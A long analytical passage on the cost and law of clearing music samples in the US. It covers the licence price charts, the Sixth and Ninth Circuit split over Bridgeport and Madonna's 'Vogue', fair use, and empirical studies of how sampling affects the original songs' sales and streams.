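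On this chart, a small piece of a well-known record costs as much as extensive use of an obscure one, which helps explain why producers looked for forgotten records. The recording fee is $50,000 for famous works and $100,000 for superstars' works, and in both cases the publisher takes all of the new composition. The flat fees suit hits, because a musician paying one cent a copy would have to sell 250,000 copies before the $2,500 fee became the better deal.

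DiCola then priced two albums song by song and sample by sample. He found that Public Enemy's *Fear of a Black Planet* (1990) would have lost $4.47 on every copy and the Beastie Boys' *Paul's Boutique* (1989) $7.87. With sales of 1.5 million and 2.5 million copies, the losses would have totaled about $6.8 million and $19.8 million.

Those figures use plausible prices from around 2011, not quotes from the songs' owners. They assume that every owner agrees, that the label clears everything before release, when prices are lower, and that the albums keep all their samples. They leave out lawyers, agents and the work of tracking payments, so Menell thinks they greatly understate the real cost.

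The estimate may also overstate the cost, because no label would have paid these sums. A label would have cut samples, replayed parts or bargained for a bulk price, and some owners would have settled for less once they saw that the album couldn't earn enough to pay everyone. The estimate is best read as a measure of how far the two albums, as released, were from making money at modern prices, not of what clearance has cost any real musician.

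Techdirt's *How Copyright Law Makes Sample-Based Music Impossibly Expensive* quotes McLeod as saying that the Beastie Boys' side did clear many of the samples on *Paul's Boutique*, at the much lower rates of 1989. Mario Caldato Jr., an engineer on the album, put the bill at more than $250,000, or about ten cents a copy over 2.5 million copies. McLeod and DiCola guess that the album contains between 100 and 300 samples, so if the money covered all of them, the average price was between about $800 and $2,500.

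These figures rest on an engineer's recollection and a guess at the number of samples, but the gap between ten cents and $7.87 is too wide to be explained by errors in them. The group paid for much of its dense collage and could still afford to make it, so requiring permission did not by itself rule out that kind of music. Collage became unaffordable when owners learned what samples were worth and raised their prices.

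### Claims that add up to more than the song

Prices become a bigger problem as samples accumulate, because each owner negotiates alone. If a song uses five samples and each publisher asks for 25% of the composition, the demands add up to 125%, leaving no share for the new song's writers. Economists call this royalty stacking, and it can happen even when each demand is reasonable by itself. If a record would earn $100 before licences and ten owners each ask for $15, nobody makes the record and the owners get nothing. A single owner of all ten samples would know to ask for less than $100 in total.

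Rubin told McLeod and DiCola that licensing a song with two or more samples was impractical. That was too strong for the whole period, since the 1993 hits in McLeish's collection that used samples averaged nearly three each, though nobody knows how many of those samples the labels cleared. His claim is more plausible for musicians without a hit to pay for the samples.

Stacking gets worse when the sampled record itself contains samples. In an interview that Techdirt quotes, McLeod gives the example of Public Enemy's "Fight the Power", which contains 20 samples. Someone who wants to sample it needs 22 permissions: one from Def Jam for the recording, one from Public Enemy's publisher for the composition, and one for each of the 20 older songs from their publishers. If an agent charged DMG's $850 for each, the fees would be $18,700, compared with $1,700 for a record without samples. Jay-Z's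 "Takeover" (2001) uses less than two seconds of KRS-One's voice. Willey reports that Jay-Z also had to license the other samples in KRS-One's song, although none of them can be heard in "Takeover".

Labels also clear uses that the law may not require them to clear. In "Takeover", Jay-Z stretches the word "fame" as David Bowie did in his 1975 hit, and the label got Bowie's permission for that too. McLeod and DiCola's later article, *Non-Infringing Uses in Digital Sampling*, found that the music business demanded a licence in almost every instance, regardless of the law's exceptions. Some of the people they interviewed had never worked with an artist who relied on fair use, and one had not heard of the doctrine.

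An owner who knows that the others have already agreed can also hold out for more. A producer might clear four samples for $5,000 each and need a fifth. Before the song is recorded, the fifth owner could ask only what the sample is worth to it, perhaps $5,000. Once the song is finished, and dropping the sample would mean $30,000 of remixing and remastering, the owner can ask for nearly that much. If the owner refuses, the producer may have wasted the money spent on the other four.

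Dean Garfield, a lawyer who had worked for the record industry's trade association, told McLeod and DiCola that clearance had not held anyone's music back, because a producer who is refused one snippet can use another. He is right about generic samples, such as a drum hit, and being able to switch limits what an owner can charge. But the replacement needs clearing too, at another $700 or more for the first stage. Switching also doesn't help a producer who chose a particular record because listeners will recognize it.

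Some labels tried to avoid refusals by ruling out certain rights holders in advance. When De La Soul began *Stakes Is High* (1996), their record company gave them a list of people not to sample. It included George Clinton, who was in a legal dispute with his old label; Serge Gainsbourg, whose family was fighting over his estate; and George Harrison, who disliked rap. The list saved time and money, but the group had to consider clearance before choosing what to sample.

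De La Soul's first six albums, which the label Tommy Boy released between 1989 and 2001, did not reach the main streaming services until March 2023. In 2016 Mannis-Gardner, who had worked on the group's new record, said she understood that Warner Music was uncomfortable licensing much of the older music because of allegedly uncleared samples. Posdnuos, a member of the group, has also blamed early contracts that named only vinyl and cassettes, which left it unclear whether they covered digital sales. Tommy Boy later regained the albums and planned to stream them in 2019, but the group objected to the share of the income it would get. The music came out after the publisher Reservoir bought Tommy Boy in 2021 and reached an agreement with the group.

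### Did clearance help the major labels?

Many critics of clearance argue that it favoured the major record companies over the independents, partly because a fixed cost is higher per copy for a song that sells less. DMG's $1,700 works out at 34 cents a copy for a song that sells 5,000 copies and a third of a cent for one that sells 500,000. Independent artists also lack the contacts of a major label's staff, so, as Willey explains, they may wait months for an answer and then be charged more. Dr. Dre could make deals directly with George Clinton, who thought licences could be cheap, while a newcomer would have had to write to the company.

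The majors both buy and sell licences. An artist on a major label can sample the company's own back catalogue, and two majors that expect to need each other's recordings have reason to offer each other reasonable terms. According to the legal scholarship that Saúde reviews, labels hesitated to sue one another because a lawsuit could provoke retaliation. An independent without old hits has no recordings to offer in exchange. Companies that own old catalogues but release little new music, such as Bridgeport and Tuff, did not fear retaliation and sued freely.

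This is a good reason to expect the majors' market share to grow after 1991, and Saúde tested whether it did. She sorted the labels behind her 800 chart entries into the six major companies, their subsidiaries, labels set up jointly with an artist, independents that used a major's distribution, and full independents. Labels with distribution deals are hard to classify. Death Row, the label behind Dr. Dre's *The Chronic*, operated as an independent but reached shops through Interscope and Atlantic. Saúde therefore ran the test twice, counting such labels once as independent and once as major.

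The majors' share fell after the ruling, instead of rising as she had expected. The fall was not statistically significant with the distribution deals excluded. It was larger with them included, and weakly significant, at the 90% level, under two of her three methods.

Her result counts against a large and rapid shift to the majors, but there are several reasons not to put too much weight on it. Her figures for the two years before the ruling imply that the majors and their subsidiaries already had an average of 40 of the 50 songs on each chart, which left little room for a rise. Many artists on the 1992 charts had signed their contracts before the ruling. Some of the label names are also unreliable. Billboard's online archive credits some of these songs to a company that did not exist until 1998, so somebody must have changed the records later.

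A chart also includes only records that were released and promoted. Songs that musicians abandoned because they couldn't clear the samples never appear, and other songs take their places, perhaps from other independents. The independents could therefore have kept their share of the chart while losing their most sample-heavy artists.

Such a chart would miss popular mashups that earned nothing. One of the two best-known mashup records of 2004 was Danger Mouse's *The Grey Album*, which combined Jay-Z's *The Black Album* with the Beatles' *The White Album*. Danger Mouse pressed 3,000 copies. EMI, which owned the Beatles' recordings, sent legal threats, and fans protested online by downloading the album 100,000 times in a day. Nobody earned anything from it. The other, an authorised record that Jay-Z made later that year with the rock band Linkin Park, sold five million copies. Other mashup artists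 made their living outside record sales. Menell notes that iTunes and a CD distributor dropped an album by Girl Talk, who builds his songs entirely from samples, over legal worries, and that top mashup DJs could earn more than $100,000 a show. A study of record sales would miss that income too.

Survivorship bias can hide a loss of independent music, but that possibility isn't evidence that a loss occurred. Other evidence is mixed. Watson found that the most prominent artists reduced their sampling most, which is not what one would expect if stars had simply paid for licences. Small artists could often sample without a licence because they went unnoticed. Artists in the middle probably faced the hardest choice, since they sold enough records to attract a claim but not enough to pay for the licences.

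The record industry was also consolidating for reasons unrelated to sampling. The six majors already had over 90% of US record sales by 1992, and the wave of mergers that eventually reduced them to three had begun in the late 1980s. In 1991 the New York Times journalist David Browne reported that the switch from LPs to CDs strained the independents' finances and that they were losing their most popular bands to the majors. He thought independent rap labels with a major's distribution were doing comparatively well. Myer and Kleck (2007), also covered in Saúde's review, date the majors' purchases of independent rap labels to about 1997, when rap was becoming more common on the main pop chart. They found that the majors bought cautiously, waiting for a label to have a hit. A company would have wanted a successful rap label at that point regardless of what samples cost.

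Clearance could still have helped the majors gain market share, since each merger put more old recordings under one owner and made them easier for that owner's artists to use. Nobody has measured this effect. Measuring it would require tracking labels as well as songs, and comparing independents that relied on sampling with similar ones that didn't, over the years when the labels tightened their rules. So far, published prices and testimony from people who handle clearance requests strongly support the claim that clearance made life harder for independent sample-based musicians, but the evidence that it increased the majors' market share is weak.

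### Catalogues with ready-made licences

Some companies now sell recordings that musicians can sample on terms set in advance. *Another Cog in the Machine* (2022), a law journal article, lists sample marketplaces among the alternatives to federal court, which many artists avoid because it is slow and expensive. Tracklib, one of these services, offers a subscription that includes clearance of any number of samples without extra fees. This is close to a blanket licence, which covers many uses of a whole catalogue. The musician does not have to search for owners, wait for an answer, or risk a refusal after finishing a song.

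WAVS's *Royalty vs Royalty Free* describes terms that deal more directly with fixed costs. Some of the company's samples carry no royalties. Independent musicians can use the others without clearance until the song passes one million streams or a major label distributes it. They can then negotiate a deal or accept standard terms, which give the sample's creator a share based on the type of licence and how many seconds of the sample the song uses. Payment comes only after the song has succeeded, so an unknown producer can afford to use several samples. Because the standard terms are set from the start, the creator can't demand more when the song becomes a hit.

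Both services have a limited selection because they can license only music whose owners have joined. A producer who wants a new drum loop or a forgotten soul record has a good chance of finding something suitable, but one who wants to sample a particular hit will often still have to ask its label and publisher and pay whatever they charge.

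## Bridgeport v. Dimension Films (2005) and the courts that refused its rule

Record companies were clearing very short samples years before any appeals court required it. In 2005 the Sixth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, held that anyone who copies part of a sound recording into a new one needs a licence, however little they take.

### Eight hundred defendants

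The plaintiffs were four related companies. Bridgeport Music and Southfield Music published songs, while Westbound Records and Nine Records dealt in recordings. Their catalogue included work by George Clinton's band Funkadelic, which hip-hop producers often sampled. In May 2001 they sued about 800 defendants, alleging nearly 500 counts of unlicensed sampling and related wrongs. The complaint and its exhibits ran to almost 1,000 pages. According to the trial judge in Nashville, the defendants seemed to include nearly everyone who made urban music, but the plaintiffs rarely explained what each had done. He split the complaint into 476 lawsuits, one for each disputed song.

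The companies sued while the law on short samples was still unsettled, so the bright-line rule did not cause the wave of litigation, but it did make the remaining claims over recordings easier to win. Some claims were already worth a lot. In a related case, a jury found that the Notorious B.I.G.'s "Ready to Die" infringed Bridgeport's rights in "Singing in the Morning". Cronin notes that the Sixth Circuit later held the $3.5 million in punitive damages unconstitutionally excessive.

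One of the 476 lawsuits concerned *I Got the Hook Up*, a 1998 film with N.W.A's "100 Miles and Runnin'" on its soundtrack. Dimension Films settled in 2002, leaving No Limit Films to defend the case. Bridgeport lost its claim over the composition because it had signed a release in 1998 that covered No Limit's use. The judge later ordered the Bridgeport side to pay $41,813.30 towards No Limit's legal costs, partly because of how the Bridgeport side had conducted the case. The remaining claim was Westbound's, over the recording of Funkadelic's "Get Off Your Ass and Jam", from which the N.W.A song had looped two seconds of guitar.

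The trial judge listened to both songs and ruled for No Limit, concluding that no reasonable juror, even one who knew Clinton's music, would recognise the source without being told. On appeal, Westbound did not challenge his description of the sample. It argued that he should not have asked whether the copying was slight, and Judge Ralph Guy and his colleagues agreed. Guy added in a footnote that they would have reached the same result as the trial judge under his test, so the choice between a standard and a rule decided the appeal.

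### The word "entirely"

Guy took the rule from section 114(b) of the Copyright Act, under which the rights in a recording do not extend to a new one that "consists entirely of an independent fixation of other sounds", meaning sounds performed and recorded afresh. Congress first protected sound recordings in 1971 and added the word "entirely" in 1976. Guy inferred that the owner's rights do extend to a new recording that contains a sample, because only some of its sounds are new. On that reading, only the owner may sample the recording, however short or unrecognisable the sample is.

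He also had to explain why a musician may take three notes from a composition but not from a recording, and he answered that sampling is "a physical taking rather than an intellectual one". He reasoned that a producer who samples has taken something of value, or there would have been no point in taking it. He gave little weight to the records of Congress's debates because nobody was sampling digitally in 1971. If the court had misread the law, he wrote, the record industry could ask Congress to change it.

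The ruling covered only digital sampling of recordings, so courts would still ask whether a new song was substantially similar to an older composition. Guy did not decide whether copying a single note would infringe, since the Act defines a sound recording as a "series" of sounds. He also said the new rule should not count towards a finding of wilful copying in disputes that had begun before it.

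### Testing the judges' practical arguments

Guy thought a clear test would benefit both musicians and courts. His practical arguments can be checked against what is known about the music business.

The rule's most obvious advantage is that it is easy to enforce. With hundreds of sampling disputes pending before one judge, Kaplow's analysis would favour a rule, because the court would not have to listen to each pair of songs and guess what an audience would notice. But a licence requirement for parodies and book reviews would be just as easy to enforce, and copyright law does not impose one. The rule also removes only one question from a lawsuit, since the owner still has to prove that somebody sampled the record. That is hardest for the brief, heavily altered samples that are lawful under a de minimis test. The parties can still dispute who owns the recording and whether anyone gave permission.

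Guy expected the market to keep prices down, since no label could charge more for a sample than it would cost to re-record the part. If so, a recording's fame would have little effect on the price, because a session guitarist can replay a famous riff for about the same fee as an obscure one. But in the price chart that McLeod and DiCola updated, a small sample of a famous recording costs at least ten times as much as one of an obscure recording. Producers evidently pay for the sound of a particular record, which a replay does not give them. Guy's limit is more plausible for generic sounds such as a drum hit. The Ninth Circuit later doubted this argument too, suggesting that licences might cost too much for amateur musicians.

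Guy's third point was that "sampling is never accidental". A composer may unconsciously reuse a melody, but a producer knows when he is copying a recording and can ask permission first. However, a company that later uses the finished song, as No Limit did when it put an eight-year-old N.W.A track in a film, may not know that it contains a sample, especially one that nobody would recognise. Deliberate copying does not always infringe, either. Courts will excuse a composer who knowingly borrows three notes from an older song if the borrowing is slight enough.

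The evidence better supports his argument that artists can replay a riff in the studio. Most of the 1993 songs in McLeish's collection already used interpolation. Early versions of "Hurricane", by the rapper Ye (formerly Kanye West), sampled "MSD PT2", an instrumental that four musicians had made in 2018, but the version on his 2021 album *Donda* replayed the music. In *Artist Revenue Advocates v. Kanye Omari West* (2026), Judge Michelle Williams Court of the US District Court for the Central District of California dismissed the recording claim over the album version because the plaintiff's own expert had found no sample in it. She sent the claim over the earlier versions to trial.

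Replaying a recording does not remove every legal risk, though. Ye escaped the composition claim only because Artist Revenue Advocates, the company that sued him, had no valid written transfer of the songwriters' rights. A replay can also lead to a lawsuit over the imitation of a singer's voice. *Tiny Takes, Big Consequences* (Fernandez, 2025) describes Yung Gravy's 2022 hit "Betty (Get Money)", whose producers had permission to use the composition of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up". Astley sued because the singer on the new track imitated his voice, and the parties settled in 2023.

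Some producers also need the recording itself. Cronin quotes a *Harvard Law Review* case note arguing that the new expression in a rap track, unlike a written concerto, does not exist apart from the sounds its maker used. A guitarist can copy Funkadelic's riff fairly well, but nobody can re-record a dead singer's voice. Producers who rely on such recordings would have to make a different kind of music if they took Guy's alternative of recreating the sound in a studio.

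### Madonna's horn hit

The Ninth Circuit considered the same legal question in 2016, in a case over Madonna's "Vogue" (1990). The record's producer, Shep Pettibone, had recorded a song called "Love Break" in the early 1980s. VMG Salsoul, which claimed the rights to "Love Break", alleged that he had copied a burst of brass from it, a four-note chord lasting 0.23 seconds. According to VMG's experts, Pettibone filtered out the other instruments, raised the pitch by a semitone, shortened the chord and added effects. He then used the altered chord to build a double hit. The single and double hits together occur five or six times in each of the disputed versions of "Vogue".

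The defendants denied sampling anything. VMG relied on a man who swore that he had worked as Pettibone's assistant and had seen him order the copying, but VMG had hired the man before it sued. For the appeal, the judges assumed that he was telling the truth. Two of the three held that no reasonable jury could find that an average audience would recognise the sample, so VMG lost. They pointed to VMG's main expert, who had first concluded that Pettibone copied both a single and a double hit, then changed his mind after hearing the brass without the other instruments. Judge Susan Graber reasoned that if a trained musician listening for copying could not identify what had been copied, ordinary listeners would not be able to either.

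Graber then rejected the Sixth Circuit's reading of section 114(b). She wrote that every sentence in it limits the owner's rights, so it would be strange to find a hidden extension of those rights in one of them. She also thought Guy had made a logical mistake, because exempting wholly independent recordings does not make all others infringing. She compared this to grass that is wet whenever it has rained, but may also be wet without rain because somebody watered it.

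The best evidence for her reading is a 1976 House report that describes infringement as reproducing "all or any substantial portion" of the sounds in a recording. Guy had set legislative history aside because digital sampling came later. Graber replied that the technology did not affect what Congress had meant, and that people could already copy small parts of recordings in the 1970s. She also pointed out that courts excuse trivial copying of photographs, even though copying part of a photograph is as physical as copying part of a record.

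Her reading still gives "entirely" a purpose, because a record that mixes imitation with some copied sound loses the automatic protection for imitations. A court then has to ask whether the copying was more than trivial.

Judge Barry Silverman dissented. He compared sampling to theft, which is still theft when the thief takes only a little. He argued that Section 106 already gives owners an exclusive right to reproduce their recordings, so Guy had not invented a new one. This argument is better than the inference from "entirely", but the owners of books and photographs have the same exclusive right, and courts still apply the de minimis exception to copying of their works. Silverman also thought that listeners could plainly hear the horns, and that they did what Pettibone wanted. His test was whether a sound was useful to the new record, while Graber's was whether listeners would connect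 it with the old one.

Silverman also noted that the Sixth Circuit's rule had governed the music business in Nashville for eleven years without disaster and without any response from Congress. Graber gave little weight to congressional silence about one appeals court's decision. The lack of a visible disaster is also weak evidence, because musicians may have abandoned songs they could not clear, and Nashville's success in other kinds of music would not reveal the loss.

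### Fair use for samples

The Sixth Circuit had no reason to rule on fair use, because the trial judge had found no infringement and so never considered the defence. Judge Guy's amended opinion left the trial judge free to consider it on remand.

The de minimis exception protects samples that nobody would recognise, while fair use, after *Campbell*, works best when listeners recognise the source and hear a comment on it. A producer who hides half a second of brass in a dense mix is not commenting on the record it came from. He can argue that he took little and that nobody will buy his song instead of the original, but the owner can reply that he has avoided a licence fee. Because the Sixth Circuit does not apply the exception to sound recordings, a sample that listeners barely notice may be harder to defend there than an obvious quotation.

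A defendant has won on fair use with that kind of quotation. Drake's "Pound Cake / Paris Morton Music 2" (2013) opens with about 35 seconds of "Jimmy Smith Rap", a spoken track by the jazz musician Jimmy Smith. Smith had said that jazz would last and other music would not. Drake's version cuts and rearranges his words to make the claim about "real music" instead of jazz. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, Drake's label, Cash Money, had a licence for the recording but not for the composition. Smith's estate registered the composition after the album came out and then demanded that the defendants stop using it.

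In 2017, a federal judge in New York ruled that Drake's sampling of Smith's track in "Pound Cake" was fair use. A Second Circuit panel agreed in *Estate of Smith v. Graham* (2020). It held that Drake had criticised the original by turning a boast about jazz into a claim about authenticity in any genre, and that he had taken a reasonable amount for that purpose. It also found no evidence that "Pound Cake" replaced demand for Smith's track, that the two shared an audience, or that Smith's track had an active market.

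Drake's win is of limited use to other samplers. The appeals court's decision, issued more than six years after the song came out, was a summary order, which does not bind later courts. It covered only the composition, since Cash Money had licensed the recording, and Drake's edit responded directly to Smith's words, which most samples do not do. The order also came before *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court gave less weight to a new meaning or message. Drake would still have a good argument, because his target was the work he copied, but a producer who just liked the sound of an old record would have a weaker one.

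### Why labels still ask permission

After 2016 a label in California could argue that a short, unrecognisable sample needed no licence, but it sells records throughout the country. Fernandez argues that copyright owners have reason to sue in the Sixth Circuit, where the rule almost guarantees a finding of infringement, or to threaten to sue there to get a better settlement. They can sue there only if the court has jurisdiction over the defendant, but a company with national sales may find it hard to contest this. The stricter law therefore affects music made elsewhere.

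Clearing a sample can cost less than risking a lawsuit. Suppose a label wants half a second of a moderately well-known record. At the prices in the previous section, the recording licence costs $2,500 and the agent $850, a total of $3,350. If defending a lawsuit would cost $200,000 (an invented figure), clearing the sample is cheaper whenever the chance of a lawsuit is above about 1.7%, even if the label is certain to win. Fernandez makes a similar point about settlements, which let both sides avoid an expensive and unpredictable trial.

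A winning defendant may not recover its legal fees either. The Ninth Circuit cancelled the fee award to Madonna's side and told the trial judge to reconsider it, because VMG had reasonably relied on the only appeals court ruling on the question. The same reasoning would help an owner avoid paying the defendant's fees after losing in a circuit that has not chosen between the two approaches.

Suing over an uncleared sample can also disappoint the sample's owner. In May 2026 a Los Angeles jury ordered Ye and three of his companies to pay $438,558 for playing a version of "Hurricane" with the uncleared sample at a listening party, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jury orders Kanye West to pay over $438,000 over unauthorized sample*. Rova's *Kanye West loses trial over sample used on Hurricane* reports his testimony that he later removed the sample because he had not cleared it. Complete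 Music Update's *Kanye loses uncleared sample lawsuit* (2026) reports his company's claim that the plaintiff had wanted $30 million and would lose money after paying its lawyers. The award was about 1.5% of that sum. The company has an interest in making the verdict look like a failure, but a claim over one performance of one song can easily cost more than it brings in.

The clearance system was well established before 2005. Judge Guy observed that many artists and labels already sought licences routinely, and that *Grand Upright* had led to many more requests. His ruling therefore probably changed little at the large companies. It may have mattered more to producers who had been using small samples without a licence.

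None of this work isolates the effect of either ruling. Fernandez attributes the licensing of minor samples to the 2005 rule but does not measure the effect, and McLeish's and Saúde's song counts end in 1993, before the rule existed.

Such a study would be difficult because the law differs by region but labels sell the same record everywhere. Comparing songs made in Nashville with songs made in Los Angeles would miss most of the effect if labels in both cities follow the stricter rule. A better test might compare short, disguised samples with long, recognisable ones before and after each ruling, since the two circuits disagree only about samples too slight to recognise. But a database built from samples that listeners recognise would miss many of the disguised ones.

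### The split in 2026

The practical disagreement between the two circuits is narrower than the slogans suggest:

| Unlicensed reuse | Sixth Circuit | Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| A recognisable loop copied from a recording | Infringes unless fair use | Infringes unless fair use |
| An unrecognisable fragment copied from a recording | Infringes unless fair use | Does not infringe |
| A newly played imitation of a recording | Does not infringe the recording | Does not infringe the recording |
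| An unrecognisable fragment of a composition | Does not infringe | Does not infringe |

The Supreme Court had not settled the matter as of 2026, according to Musicologize's *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films*. Even before "Vogue", most trial courts that were free to choose had declined to apply the Sixth Circuit's rule. Graber lists a federal court in Florida and a state court in New York that rejected the rule, and a federal court in Louisiana that doubted it. A federal judge in New Jersey repeated the rule without discussing it.

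In October 2025, the Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, expressly declined to choose between the Sixth and Ninth Circuits because there was no sample to measure, according to the legal commentary site Casemine. The plaintiff, Eddie Richardson, had made a hip-hop beat at 16 and believed that the rapper French Montana had used it in "Ain't Worried About Nothin". IP Update's *Ain't worried about local rules* (2025) explains that Richardson had registered his beat as a sound recording, so he had to prove actual sampling and could not rely on a resemblance. He lost because he had no such proof.

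Musicologize advises musicians in circuits that have not ruled to plan as if the Sixth Circuit's rule applied. This is sensible advice for anyone who cannot afford a lawsuit, but it means paying for samples that the Ninth Circuit would allow without a license.

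## What reuse does to the songs that are reused

Record companies usually defend a permission rule as a way to protect the market for the original song. They argue that listeners who can hear the best part of an old record in a new one will buy the old one less often. Courts consider how reuse affects the original's market under the fourth fair-use factor, and several researchers have tried to measure this effect with sales and streaming data.

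Two products are substitutes when people who get one buy less of the other, and complements when one raises demand for the other, as a film can for the songs in its soundtrack. A song that samples another could be either a substitute for it or a complement. Bedi and Schuster (2023), in *Measuring Fair Use's Market Effect*, also count the licence fee the owner loses and the possibility that the new song changes what people think of the old one. An owner could therefore gain sales from an unlicensed sample and still end up worse off.

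### Sales and streams after a sample

An early test used *All Day*, an album that Girl Talk built from 374 songs without licences. The patent attorney Mike Schuster compared the songs' sales in the year before its release with those in the year after. Sales rose, and according to TorrentFreak's *Getting Sampled by Girl Talk Boosts Sales, Research Finds*, neither the length of a sample nor the song's earlier success seemed to affect the increase. The result came from a single album and was significant at the 92.5% level, slightly below the 95% that most researchers want.

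Schuster returned to the question with two economists in *Sampling Increases Music Sales* (Schuster, Mitchell and Brown, 2019). They took about 450 sampling songs from Billboard's year-end charts for 2006 to 2015, used WhoSampled to identify the older songs sampled, and collected sales figures for those older songs. Their fixed-effects model compared each song with itself over time, so that a famous song's constantly high sales would not look like an effect of sampling. Sales of the originals rose after the new songs charted, at a significance level of 99.99%, and the gain peaked in the eighth week.

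The gain also depended on the kind of sample. In the five weeks after the new song entered the chart, the original's sales were 17.7% higher if the sample ran through the whole song, 9.1% higher if it contained lyrics and 8.1% higher if the new song belonged to a different genre. This pattern suggests that samples advertise the original, because listeners have to notice a sample before they look for its source. A disguised fragment like the horn hit in "Vogue" probably doesn't affect the original's sales.

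Schuster and colleagues estimated the average gain at only $1,263.60 over 20 weeks, or fewer than 1,300 downloads at 99 cents each.

Before measuring the fall in sampling after 1991, Watson studied how reuse affects the artists whose work is reused. Watson (2017), in *What is the Value of Re-use?*, followed daily Spotify streams for 11,682 artists in 2015 and 2016 and matched artists whose work had been sampled or covered with similar artists whose work had not. He compared their growth using difference-in-differences. If the reused artist's streams grew by 8% and the matched artist's by 5%, this method would attribute the remaining 3 percentage points to the reuse, assuming both would otherwise have grown at the same rate.

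The average gain was 3%. Little-known artists gained 6%, very prominent ones gained nothing, and artists whose work others had rarely reused before gained 15%.

Beaven (2022) used Spotify data from 2016 to 2022 in a University of Warwick student paper, *Do Songs Become More Popular After Being Sampled?* Listeners added sampled songs to playlists 20% to 40% faster for about seven weeks after a popular song reused them. The effect shrank or vanished when the original was well known or when both songs belonged to the same genre, presumably because those listeners had less to discover. Playlist additions show interest, but they don't earn money as streams do.

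The largest and most recent estimate comes from *An Evidence-Based Approach to Fair Use* (Asay, Jones and colleagues, 2025), which also used difference-in-differences and found that sampling raised streams of the sampled song by 48.4%. This is compatible with Watson's 3%, because Watson counted all of an artist's streams rather than one song's. If the sampled song normally made up 6% of the artist's streams, a 48.4% rise in that song would lift the artist's total by about 2.9%. The two studies cover different years and kinds of reuse, so the close match may be a coincidence.

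### Flops, refusals and songs already on the rise

Beaven's study and the one by Schuster and colleagues both began with successful songs that contained samples. Most songs are not successful, and a song that nobody hears cannot advertise the one it samples. An unsuccessful song might even harm the original. In two experiments, Bedi and Schuster varied what people were told about songs linked by a sample, and people thought less of the original when they believed the newer song had failed. The experiments measured opinions, not purchases, and few people hear a failed song in real life. The results still give some support to owners who care about which songs use their music.

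Copyright owners can refuse a licence, and labels clear most samples on hit records, so the data mainly cover reuse that owners approved. Owners presumably turned down some of the songs most likely to hurt them. The Girl Talk study partly avoids this problem because nobody had approved the samples, but Girl Talk was a popular artist whose fans enjoyed spotting the sources.

*Assessing the Impact of Sampling, Remixes, and Covers on Original Song Popularity* (dos Santos and Figueiredo, 2024) did not start from hits and found much less of an effect. The study narrowed about 700,000 songs on WhoSampled to 884 cases of sampling, remixing or covering with usable Google search data. For each original, it fitted one straight line to the search data from the 12 months before the new song came out and another to the 12 months after, then measured the jump between the lines. Only 82 cases, or 9.3%,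 showed a statistically significant jump.

Some of those jumps were probably chance. At the study's 5% significance level, about 44 of 884 cases would pass the test even if reuse had no effect. Not all the jumps were upward. Searches for Lana Del Rey's "Summertime Sadness" appeared to drop by 152% after she reused it in "Body Electric" five months later. Interest cannot fall by more than 100%, so the straight lines must have fitted a recent hit badly. Older songs gave clearer results. Flo Rida's 2009 single "Right Round" revived interest in Dead or Alive's "You Spin Me Round", though the revival faded within months.

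They also tested whether searches for the new song helped predict later searches for the old one. They reported that this happened in 64% of cases, which is 117 of the 182 that had already shown some sign of an effect. Those 117 are 13% of all 884 cases.

These results do not refute the positive studies, because a 3% gain would be almost impossible to detect with 24 monthly observations per song. The results suggest that the large revivals people remember are exceptions, and that an average gain can come mostly from a minority of songs.

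Timing is also a problem, because producers like to sample songs that are coming back into fashion, and an original may be gaining listeners before the new song arrives. Chartmetric's *Does Music Sampling Impact Older Tracks?*, a blog post by a music analytics company, gives the example of Fergie's "Glamorous", which was already attracting more attention before Jack Harlow reused it in "First Class". Comparing a song with its own past does not separate the effect of reuse from this existing growth. Difference-in-differences does so only if the comparison songs were rising at the same pace, and such songs are hard to find when the producer chose the original for its momentum.

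### The fee the owner gives up

Even if sampling always raised sales, an owner might prefer to be paid for it. On the price chart that McLeod and DiCola updated, a small sample from a moderately well-known recording costs $2,500, about twice the average gain that Schuster and colleagues found, and the publisher would want a payment too.

Streaming gains can be compared with fees in the same way. Suppose a stream earns a song's owners 0.4 cents in total and the licences for a sample cost $4,000. A 48.4% increase in streams would replace the lost fee only if the song would otherwise have had at least about 2.1 million streams while the increase lasted. The little-known artists who gain most in percentage terms would rarely reach that number, although many of them would also have charged less.

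An owner who grants a licence gets both the fee and the promotion, so the sales studies cannot show that owners would be better off without a permission rule. Owners who think the promotion is worth more than the fee can give samples away, as Schuster and colleagues advise music companies to do. Their better argument for changing the law is the cost of requesting permission. A producer who would have to pay an agent $700 to make the requests may give up on a sample that the owners would gladly have licensed for free.

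It is harder to say whether a court should count the lost fee at all. Bedi and Schuster describe law professor James Gibson's argument that when a cautious company buys a licence it may not need, the next copyright owner who sues can cite that payment as proof that a licence market exists and that unlicensed copying harms it. More companies then pay, and the market grows as much from fear of litigation as from any legal duty.

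This fits the labels' early habit of clearing even small samples. In a 2018 draft, Schuster and colleagues said that their results favoured fair use but were not conclusive, because courts must also consider harm to a legitimate licence market. In the published version, they argue that the results favour fair use even after accounting for that market, and they propose a limited presumption that sampling is fair. The circularity argument is strongest for samples too slight to recognise, for which the Ninth Circuit would require no licence. It is much weaker for a 20-second loop of a famous piano part, because the owner would have a good claim even if nobody had ever paid for a sample.

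### Reuse after copyright expires

The studies of sales cover only released samples, so they cannot count the songs that a permission rule prevented. Didwania (2018), in *Copyright Protection and Cumulative Creation*, studied this question using songs from the early twentieth century. When a song's copyright runs out, anyone may use it without asking or paying, but the song itself stays the same. She used an online database of music sampling to count how often later musicians used each song each year.

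A simple comparison of protected and free songs would mislead, because the free songs are older and may be better or worse known. Didwania included a fixed effect for each song, which absorbs whatever is constant about it, such as a memorable tune. She also included one for each year, which absorbs changes that affect all the songs, such as a general growth in recording or better coverage in the database. What remains is the change in a song's use when its own protection ends, measured against other songs in the same years. An invented example shows the logic:

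| Uses of the song | 1975 | 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Song A, whose copyright expires in 1980 | 2 | 9 |
| Song B, protected in both years | 4 | 6 |

Uses of song B rose by half without any change in its copyright status. If song A's copyright had continued, it would therefore have had about three uses in 1985, a third of the nine it actually had.

In Didwania's data, copyright protection cut a song's use to less than half of what it would have been in the public domain. Her 2016 working paper put use at 25% to 50% of that level, so musicians used a public-domain song two to four times as often as a protected one.

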